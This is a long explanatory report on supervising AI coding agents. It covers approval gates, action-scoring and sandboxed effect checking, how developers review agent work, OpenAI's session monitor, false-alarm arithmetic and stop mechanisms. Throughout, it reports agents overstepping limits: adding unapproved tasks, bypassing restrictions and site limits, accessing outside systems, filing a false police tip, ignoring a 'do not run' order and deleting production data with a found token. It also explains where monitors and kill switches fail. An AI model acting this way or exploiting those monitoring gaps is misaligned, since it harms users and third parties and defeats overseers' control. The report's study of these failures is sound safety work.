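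A longer task can require approval at several points. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) used Claude Code on nine of their own projects, including a Fortran program and several books. The agent wrote a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, and the user had to approve each before the next stage began. A subagent then did each task with a list of files it could change. After every block of tasks, the main agent compared the project's files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found a change not declared in any task.

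It reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped the work in four. Six of the 11 came from a program that synchronised files with cloud storage, and three involved changes the authors had requested or authorised partway through. Only one came from a subagent doing more than its task.

The main agent was less reliable than the subagents. In one book project, it asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them, took an unclear reply as consent, and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewing subagent objected that nobody had approved the tasks. The main agent edited them and started them within two minutes, without asking again. The authors later had it reverse the change.

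Nearly all the controls in this workflow were instructions to the model they were meant to restrain. The harness could have enforced the gates instead, as Claude Code does when it blocks edits until a plan is approved. The study did not compare the workflow with one that had no gates, so it cannot show how much harm the gates prevented. Its counts also come from logs the main agent wrote itself.

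### Hedwig: asking at milestones

Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 of them preferred check-ins at key milestones. Their prototype tries to learn when a particular developer wants one. Some limits are fixed, such as a folder that the agent must never edit. For other actions, Hedwig calculates a score between 0 and 1:

```
score = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w · x)))
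```

Here *x* is a list of 13 facts about the action, including the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer has refused similar actions. The weights *w* determine how much each fact counts, and Hedwig adjusts them after every decision. In the demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a list for later inspection, and those below 0.20 made the agent stop and ask.

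The tests of Hedwig used two small programming tasks with 11 file changes. Hedwig was first trained on invented decisions by a cautious developer. A separate model judged that this developer would want to approve four of the 11 changes. Hedwig asked about all four and about two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences in a written instruction file, asked about only two of the four. For an invented permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did. Each test ran once and involved no real developer, so the results show that the idea can work but not that it helps anyone.

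Salerno and colleagues warn of a more basic problem with learning from approvals. Repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software should not treat it as a preference. Hedwig takes an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wants fewer check-ins. The average Claude Code user, at 97%, would pass that threshold. Hedwig could therefore check in less often with a developer who had been approving actions without reading them. It does consider how carefully the developer reviews changes, and the developer can withdraw a permission at any time, but nobody has tested whether these safeguards are enough.

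### CAPER: judging a command by its effects

Wu and colleagues change what the approver knows. Their system, CAPER, runs a shell command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the result:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, records its system calls and holds back the output.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any reading of passwords or keys. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
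4. A model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The authors used two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 programming requests that cause harm if the agent carries them out carelessly. The second has 102 tasks in which a routine tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version is always a mistake. The table also includes YoloFS, the filesystem described earlier that shows the agent which files have changed.

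| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-damage tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

In one task, the user asked the agent to run `make migrate` to update a database, but the command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the user had asked for exactly that command. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part the task needed.

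Only the report of observed effects reduced both harm and false blocks, which a stricter approver would not have done. When CAPER's model had the conversation but no report, harm on the hidden-damage tasks fell to 17.6%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it could not tell the two apart. Asking it to predict the effects reduced harm further, to 3.9%, but did not change the rate of false blocks.

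The comparison with auto mode tested a different setup from the one most people use. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier was an OpenAI model, whereas Claude Code would normally use Anthropic's own models. The authors also designed the second set of tasks around the weakness that CAPER addresses. SABER is the fairer test, and the gap there is smaller but still large. The extra time is modest, at about half a second for each allowed command on top of roughly three seconds for the model's decision.

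The approver in all these tests was a model. A person might also decide better after reading "this build edited your shell configuration file" than after reading only `cargo build`, but this was not tested. A good report also doesn't guarantee a good decision. With a weaker model as approver, adding the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9% but raised harm from 25.5% to 33.3%.

CAPER also cannot undo anything that leaves the container, so it turns the network off. If a command updates a live service, the trial run therefore shows only that the command tried to connect. This is often the case for deployments and changes to remote databases, which are among the changes that Anthropic still advises people to review by hand.

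## Reading sessions, by people and by other models

A record of a session is useful only if someone reads it. The reader has to find the steps that matter, understand what they did, and judge them against what the supervisor asked for. In the build-command example, the step that matters is the write to the shell's configuration file, which is one journal entry among many about reading and editing code. The reader must also know that the shell runs that file whenever a terminal opens. Then they have to decide whether a request to fix the build covered this change, which depends on what the added line does and whether the developer would want it.

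Some failures do not appear in the session record. If an agent never ran the tests, only a reader who expected a test run will notice that it is missing. The request is also an incomplete standard for judging a session, because people rarely write down everything they want.

A person or another model may read the session record. A person usually knows more about the purpose of the work but can read only a small part of the record, while a model can read all of it but has only the information in the record and its own instructions.

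### How developers review agents' work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

The developers described four forms of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, they set its permissions and wrote standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then planned the work with it, often splitting a large task into pieces small enough to test separately. While the agent ran, they could watch its log and its reasoning, and afterwards they reviewed what it had produced. Their answers follow this sequence partly because the interviewer asked what they did before, during and after a run.

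Live monitoring was rare. Most of the developers made no effort to look at the agent's reasoning, and those who did only glanced at it. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with so many turns that they expected the agent to start making things up. The researchers suggest that developers rarely watched because the tasks were small and the agent finished quickly, which left little to watch. That explanation would not apply to someone who leaves an agent working overnight, and we cannot tell from the interviews whether such people watch more closely or not at all.

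The developers talked most about reviewing the work afterwards. They read the diff (a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code), ran tests, and sometimes asked another model for its opinion. How carefully they checked the work depended on the project. One developer, who worked on part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent work freely.

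Review was slow partly because the developers had not written the code. One of them spent a long time working out how the agent's program was organised in order to change a font size. Corrections added to the work because an agent asked to fix one fault may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to read everything again.

To cope with the volume, the developers took four shortcuts.

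**Checking the plan instead of the work.** Five developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. A plan is much quicker to read than the code, but it is evidence about the code only if the agent followed it. In one of Abdo and Brom's projects, described earlier, the main agent added four tasks to a list the user had already approved.

The developers took the code to be correct if the tests passed. One argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the source code, although people would then have to take full responsibility for the tests. But a test can detect only the faults that someone thought of, and often the agent wrote the test too.

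One developer skimmed, looking through the names of the new functions and comparing the agent's explanations with its actions. This can catch an obvious mismatch, but another developer estimated that agents were wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time and sounded just as confident when they were wrong.

**Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They read every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but it is weaker than it seems if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

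None of these shortcuts would have found the build script's edit to the configuration file. The plan did not include it, the tests did not cover it, and the agent's closing message was accurate but left it out. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to read, which is a fair account of why people use them. Testing is probably the safest of them, since it at least runs the code and does not depend on the agent's description of it.

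The study is small, relies on what people said about their own habits, and dates from a time when agents handled shorter tasks. The developers were experienced and had generous budgets, so people with less time or skill would probably take the same shortcuts more often.

### A platform that agents wrote and reviewed

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used Claude Code to build the software that a healthcare practice runs on, including its scheduling and payroll. She could not realistically have reviewed the code herself. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

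She described each feature she wanted and approved an approach. One agent wrote the code, and a second agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed it. She then tried the change on a private copy of the platform before deciding whether to release it. She occasionally had newly started agents audit larger parts of the system. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies and compared their answers.

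The operator had delegated the writing and most of the technical review, but she still decided what reached the live platform and which lessons went into the rulebook that the coding agent read at the start of every session. File permissions and the design of the system kept the agents away from live data. She therefore controlled the points where an agent's work would have lasting consequences, and did not need to follow every step leading to them.

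This worked well for anything she could see. She could open a page in the private copy and tell whether it behaved as she wanted. But she could not see whether a backup would restore properly or whether an audit had run to the end. For those she depended on reports from other software, and several of them were misleading:

- Several backup monitors checked that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
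- An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result.
- A monitor mistook a long job for a failed one and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

An invented example shows the pass-rate fault. Suppose a project has 100 checks, of which 88 pass, two fail and ten crash without returning anything. The report leaves out the crashed checks, so it would show a pass rate of 98% (88 out of 90) when only 88% of the checks had passed. The figure becomes less meaningful as more checks crash, and readers can't tell from it that any did.

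The operator tested the check by having the original fault recreated and confirming that the check failed when the fault was present. A supervisor who uses a model to review transcripts can similarly give it a session with a known bad step and see whether it reports the step. Ferris and Bonilla also recommend asking whether a check measures the outcome or something easier to measure, whether it ran, whether missing results stay visible, and whether its powers are limited enough that a wrong answer cannot cause damage.

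By the researchers' count, her checks covered 69 of the 84 relevant items in three public lists of security weaknesses and the US rules on health data, though this does not show that each check worked. The reviewing agents also came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have overlooked the same problems. The study covers a single case, and the operator had designed the arrangement herself, so it cannot show that the arrangement produced fewer faults than ordinary review. Its account of the failures is more convincing, because it drew on incident records and was unflattering to those involved.

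### Older research on vigilance and complacency

Psychologists studied people who monitor machines long before coding agents existed. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Norman Mackworth, in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours, one step each second. They had to respond when it jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times every half-hour. They missed about 15% of these double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

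Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examines the role of operators in highly automated systems such as chemical plants. The designer automates what can be automated and leaves the operator to watch for failures, a task people do poorly. The operator must also take over when something goes wrong, but has less practice because the machine normally does the work. Bainbridge argued that if the computer makes decisions faster than a person can check them, the operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable, and may lack the knowledge to do even that.

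Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency here means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. It occurred mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not remove it. People who used automated advice also missed problems that the system had not pointed out and followed advice that was wrong. Training and instructions did not prevent these errors.

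Much of this applies to terminal agents. Harmful steps are rare, agents usually work, and the supervisor often has something else to do, such as supervising other agents. Bainbridge's point about lost practice closely matches the developers' complaint that they no longer understood their own programs. The tendency to miss what the system does not point out is a particular concern when a model reads the sessions first, because the supervisor may assume that nothing went wrong if the model flags nothing.

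Other parts do not carry over so easily. Mackworth's observers could see each jump only once, for a moment, while someone reading a record can stop for the night, search for a file name or reread a page. The fall in attention he measured is therefore a better guide to live watching and to answering permission prompts, where Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. His observers also knew exactly what to look for, whereas an alert reader can read the line `make clean` without knowing that it deleted the source code. Rest and concentration therefore help readers find a step more than they help them understand and judge it.

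### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

A model can read far more sessions than any team of people. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives the full session: everything the agent saw, its tool calls and its written reasoning. It grades possible problems by severity, and people review the more serious ones within 30 minutes.

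OpenAI's monitor has the context to infer why an agent acted, as long as it does not simply accept the agent's stated reasons. Auto mode's classifier lacks that context because it sees neither the agent's explanations nor the output of the agent's tools.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had by then run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. At about seven alerts a day, people can examine each one properly.

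Most of the real problems came from agents trying too hard to finish the task. They tried to work around restrictions to do what the user had asked, and some tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had seen no sign that the agents had aims beyond the task.

A low number of alerts could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed a lot. OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor didn't miss much is that it flagged every case employees had reported separately, along with others they hadn't reported. This is encouraging, but it isn't a demanding test, because employees can report only what they notice, and those cases are probably easier than average for a monitor to find.

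A monitor may also share the weaknesses of the agent it checks, especially if both are the same model. OpenAI reduces this risk by running several monitors over each session, including older models. Using its strongest model still makes sense, since a weaker one may not be able to interpret what the agent was doing.

OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from local or custom-built setups, which the company was working to include. If there were 30 million sessions in total, the missing 0.1% would be 30,000. These sessions are also unlikely to be typical, because someone who runs an agent through their own program may have left out other safeguards too. The sessions that most need reading could therefore be among those the monitor never receives. A smaller organisation, with less control over how its staff start agents, would probably have a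 larger gap.

Thirty minutes is fast for human review but slow compared with the pace of an agent. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so most such turns would end before anyone looked at the alert. The system is therefore mainly useful for observation. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster version could eventually check actions before they run, as auto mode and Auto-review do.

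The monitor is also limited to the session record, so it could not report the build script's edit to the configuration file unless the record included what the build's processes had written.

### How false alarms can overwhelm reviewers

Seven alerts a day is few enough to manage. But because serious problems are rare, a monitor that wrongly flags even a small share of ordinary sessions can raise far more false alarms than real ones. The figures in this example are invented.

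Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 sessions a month, and 20 of them contain a step that a supervisor would want to know about. A monitor catches 90% of these 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions, so it flags 18 real problems and about 1,000 harmless sessions. Only about one in 57 alarms is real, although the monitor is right about 99% of all sessions.

In general, if *r* is the share of sessions with a real problem, *c* is the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of harmless sessions it flags, then:

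```
share of alarms that are real = (r × c) / (r × c + (1 - r) × f)
```

With *r* at 0.0002, the result depends mostly on *f*. A monitor that caught all 20 problems would raise the share of real alarms only from 1.8% to 2%. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference, as the table shows. The table assumes that a person needs ten minutes to review each alarm.

| Monitor (invented figures) | Real problems flagged, out of 20 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time per month |
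| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Flags 1% of harmless sessions | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 170 hours |
| Flags 0.1% | 18 | 100 | 15% | 20 hours |
| Flags 0.01% | 18 | 10 | 64% | 5 hours |
| Flags 1%, then a second model rereads the alarms | 15 | 50 | 23% | 11 hours |

In the first row, reviewing the alarms is a full-time job. The last row assumes that the second model clears 95% of the false alarms but also dismisses three real problems. Auto mode's second stage involves the same trade-off. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the reviewers would have done without the second model. If they had no time to read all 1,018 alarms and read only the first hundred, they would have found about two of the 18 real problems.

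The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the monitor judges each tool call or the whole session. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per call, a session of 200 calls has an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, errors will often cluster around one unusual project, which is easier to deal with because the supervisor can correct the cause once.

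Human reviewers also make mistakes, which the calculations so far have not included. Someone who has just cleared 50 harmless alarms will expect the next to be harmless too, and may dismiss a real problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes reviewers wrongly dismissing flags in a related task. Automated monitors had flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. In some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in use too long. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

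Anthropic has also run a real search on a much larger scale. In several security tests, Claude models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they got into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

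At one minute each, people would have needed about 85 years of full-time work to read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, so they could only join such a search near the end. Most of the flags were not mistakes in the usual sense, because Anthropic had deliberately made the first scan broad and a web address does not prove harm. The result depends heavily on how well Claude read the transcripts, and finding four known incidents again is a limited test of that.

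### The false police tip and other late discoveries

A supervisor can have a complete record of an event for months without knowing it happened. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites. The company sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

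In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On the evening of 18 July, it filled in a form on a police website, saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page.

At least two records existed of the false tip Claude submitted to a Philadelphia police website. One was Anthropic's transcript of the run, which the company later used to work out what had happened, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The other was the website's copy of the tip. The site had marked it as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Police found it only after Anthropic told them about the tip, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia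 crime website* (2026).

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic then shut down the automated test responsible and added a further check for future tests. Until then, the test could presumably have produced another false tip.

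The spam filter limited the harm but also made discovery less likely. If the tip had reached a detective, someone would probably have asked where it came from. Instead, the filter stopped it without the police seeing it, much as a sandbox can block a write without the developer knowing.

Reading the transcript might not have been enough. The tip mentions a description, and a reader would have had to check the web page to learn that it did not describe a suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A reader or monitoring model that checked each step against those rules could have approved the submission. To see the problem, they would have had to think about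 what happens to a murder tip after someone sends it.

In another case in the October report, Anthropic had asked Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. This was hard to spot because, in a transcript, the click that submits a form can look exactly like the click that opens the next page. To tell them apart, the reader would need to know how the website worked or see the page that came back.

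The tip was not the only late discovery. The incidents in the security tests went unnoticed for longer:

| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Earliest unauthorised access among the first three incidents | April 2026 | Review of transcripts began on 23 July 2026 | About three months |
| Unauthorised access in a fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months |
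| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

Transcripts existed in every case, but routine reading led to neither of Anthropic's two discoveries about the security tests. Anthropic says a disclosure by OpenAI about its own models prompted the July review, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. That review relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set of them, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

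Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring of internal coding agents left out evaluations. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, and for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is reasonable for estimating how often a common fault occurs but poor for finding a single event, because a review of one transcript in ten would miss any given transcript 90% of the time.

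Records can also be deleted before anyone discovers a problem. Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default, so a developer who learned of a problem 72 days later would have no transcript to read unless they had changed the setting or kept a copy. A supervisor who reads only when something seems wrong should keep records for much longer than they expect to need them. They should also note which sessions someone has read, because in a folder of transcripts an unread session looks the same as one that was read and found to have no problems.

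Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also added checks to detect and block the behaviour. When the company tested these checks, they stopped every reported case, but it already knew about those cases, so the test is weaker evidence about new ones. The company is still scanning older transcripts, including those from its own staff's use of Claude, and plans to disclose what it finds.

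## Interrupting an agent in time

An interruption limits harm only if something harmful is still running and the stop command can reach it. Pressing Escape affects only some of the programs involved. Before pressing it, the supervisor has to notice the problem and decide to act, which usually takes much longer than the stop itself.

### What a stop command reaches

On Linux and macOS, one program stops another by asking the kernel to send it a signal, a short numbered message. Three signals matter most here:

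- `SIGINT` asks a process to stop. Ctrl+C normally sends it, and the process can tidy up first or ignore it.
- `SIGTERM` makes the same kind of request. The `kill` command sends it by default.
- `SIGKILL` ends a process without giving it a chance to respond, so a file it was writing may be left incomplete.

In an ordinary terminal, Ctrl+C sends `SIGINT` to every process in the foreground group, which normally includes the command and the programs it started. A full-screen agent usually reads the keys itself, so the harness decides what a key press does. If the supervisor interrupts the earlier `cargo build`, the sequence is roughly this:

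1. The harness receives the key press and cancels the tool call.
2. It signals the shell it started, or the whole group of processes that the shell belongs to.
3. Cargo and the build script stop, if the signal reached them and they did not ignore it.
4. The harness marks the call as interrupted and waits for the supervisor.

A signal sent only to the shell does not automatically reach its child processes. If the shell exits, they can keep running, and the operating system assigns them a new parent. Signalling the whole process group reaches more of them, but a process can leave its group, and background servers often do so to keep running after the terminal closes. A Docker container runs under Docker's own background service, so ending the command that launched it may leave it running. If the agent has scheduled a job for midnight, there is no process to stop yet. After an interruption,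 a supervisor should therefore list the running processes and scheduled jobs rather than assume that a quiet screen means the work has ended.

Windows has no full equivalent of Unix signals, but a harness can put a command and its descendants in a "job object" and end them together.

A signal sent to a local program cannot cancel a request that another computer has already accepted. If the agent runs a program that sends a server a request to delete an account, stopping the program ends the wait for a reply, but the server will normally still delete the account. A command started on a remote machine may also keep running after the connection closes.

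Typing "stop" is less reliable than pressing the stop key, because the harness passes the word to the model as text and the model may not comply. In December 2025, according to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a user of the code editor Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted a critical bug in how the product enforced plan mode.

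### Noticing, deciding and stopping

The time during which a harmful action continues has three parts:

```
exposure = time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect
```

If the action does harm at a steady rate, the damage is that rate multiplied by the exposure, until nothing is left to damage.

A case from September 2026 shows how little time there can be to interrupt an agent. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relays a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well, but the agent also had to rebuild a testing environment that contained Windows junctions, which are pointers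 to folders stored elsewhere. It treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files.

The two reports agree, apart from rounding, but they are not independent. SC Media UK summarises TechRadar, which relies on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. Because the claim has only one source, TechRadar is right to say the agent "allegedly" deleted the files. The figures are still a useful example because they are technically unsurprising.

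At a steady pace, 48,218 files in 103 seconds is about 468 a second.

| Exposure | Files deleted | Files saved |
| -: | -: | -: |
| 1 second | 470 | 47,700 |
| 10 seconds | 4,700 | 43,500 |
| 30 seconds | 14,000 | 34,200 |
| 60 seconds | 28,100 | 20,100 |
| 103 seconds or more | 48,218 | 0 |

Ten seconds would be a very fast response, because the supervisor would have to be looking at the right window, realise that a command meant to clear a test folder was deleting live files, and press the key. The command may not have mentioned the live folder, since the junctions led there. If the supervisor had stepped away for a few minutes, the deletion would have finished before they returned.

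The number of files saved can also overstate the benefit of stopping early. The deletion damaged the project's Git repository so badly that its history was unrecoverable, according to SC Media UK. Git stores history in many small files, usually inside the project folder, and losing a few of them can make much of it unreadable. A stop after ten seconds might have saved 90% of the files and still left the history broken. The developer had no remote copy to restore it from.

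Users do not necessarily notice slower deletions sooner. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes asking Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder. It began deleting files across the whole drive. The successful deletions gave no warning, and the user noticed only when error messages appeared for files that Codex lacked permission to delete. They put the loss at 700 GB.

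In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe quotes an agent as saying that its delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes. That figure comes from the agent, and even if it is correct, the user may have had only a few seconds to save the source code, because the command may have removed it first and then stalled.

Software can help a supervisor notice a problem sooner. In the September case, a program that raised an alarm at the hundredth deletion would have done so after about a fifth of a second. It would also raise many false alarms, because ordinary builds delete thousands of temporary files. If the program paused the command instead of ending it, a false alarm would delay a build rather than ruin it. On Linux and macOS, the `SIGSTOP` signal freezes a process and `SIGCONT` lets it continue, so a supervisor could take several minutes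 to decide without losing more files. However, a frozen process may lose its network connections.

### The PocketOS deletion

Some actions finish before anyone could respond. Cursor, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of Crane's company, PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

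By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials did not match. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which contained the live database.

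Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, but a supervisor would not have had nine seconds to stop it. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company's system carried out such requests immediately, with no way to undo them. Pressing Escape after Railway had accepted the request would have ended the agent's session but not stopped the deletion. In the formula, the harm reached its maximum with the first request, so even a one-second response would have been too slow.

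The better opportunity to interrupt came earlier, while the agent was searching for a token. A supervisor might have asked why an agent with a problem in the test system was opening unrelated files. But this sign is subtle, and the search may have lasted only a few seconds.

Reports disagree about how much PocketOS lost, mainly because they describe different days. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover the most recent months, which is consistent with the situation when Crane wrote. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, includes later news from both sides that Railway had restored the data on the Sunday, two days after the deletion.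 Abdelwahab says the customer got all of it back.

Crane had also written that the deletion destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Abdelwahab explains that the request made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, but Railway held separate disaster backups at another site. Crane's description was reasonable given what he could see, but the data still existed.

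Railway's chief executive told Leib that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, but the outage lasted longer than that. Crane had alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, yet his customers still spent Saturday unable to find the bookings of people who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

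Other customers cannot count on the same help. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux asked Railway for help after an agent overwrote a live database. Railway sent an automated reply saying that it did not restore data after "user-initiated actions like this". The user was on a cheaper plan without backups.

Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs, matching the existing delay for deletions made through its website. This helps far more than a faster stop key would, because it gives a supervisor time to notice the request and cancel it. Limiting the token to its original purpose and storing a backup elsewhere would also have reduced the danger without relying on anyone to react quickly.

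Irreversible actions seem to be a small minority. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls through its public interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But at that average rate, a session of 200 calls would include one or two actions that an interruption could not undo once the agent had sent the request.

### OpenAI's central halt

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping the AI models that run in its research. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describe how it works:

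1. A new research job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. Any job that involves an agent must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. The job attaches its identifier to every request for model output.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the engine produces no more output for that job.

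OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because research teams constantly write and change their own job code, while the engines share a small number of routes. If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests until it returns. This is a cautious choice, because it means a fault in one service can halt a lot of harmless research.

OpenAI's halt takes at most 35 seconds from "the moment when Control Room receives an instruction to stop a job", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The delay comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions so the engines don't have to check each time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the exposure formula, and the other parts were much longer in a real incident two months earlier.

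In September 2026, an internal OpenAI research agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that a monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the relevant request, and a person acknowledged it about three minutes later. The training run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI blamed confusion over whether the monitor should have stopped the run automatically.

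Noticing therefore took about 15 minutes, and deciding and stopping together took nearly two and a half hours. A 35-second halt would have made little difference while everyone thought someone or something else was responsible for ordering it.

OpenAI already had a rule intended to prevent such delays. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert indicated a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to show that it was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. The alert in September easily met the first target. If the rule covered that run, the pause missed the second by about two hours. The rule is sensible because it has staff pause when they are unsure rather than wait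 for proof that something is wrong. A small team could adopt it without any special software.

Control Room also stops only the model. According to ETV Bharat, the job's own code keeps running after the halt. If an agent had started the September file deletion on a system like this, the halt would have prevented its next command, but the deletion would have continued to the last file. Someone would have had to stop the deletion separately by signaling the process on the machine where it was running.

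The system covers OpenAI's research, not Codex users' sessions. CIOL adds that the company has not said how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those stops followed a false alarm.

### How often people interrupt

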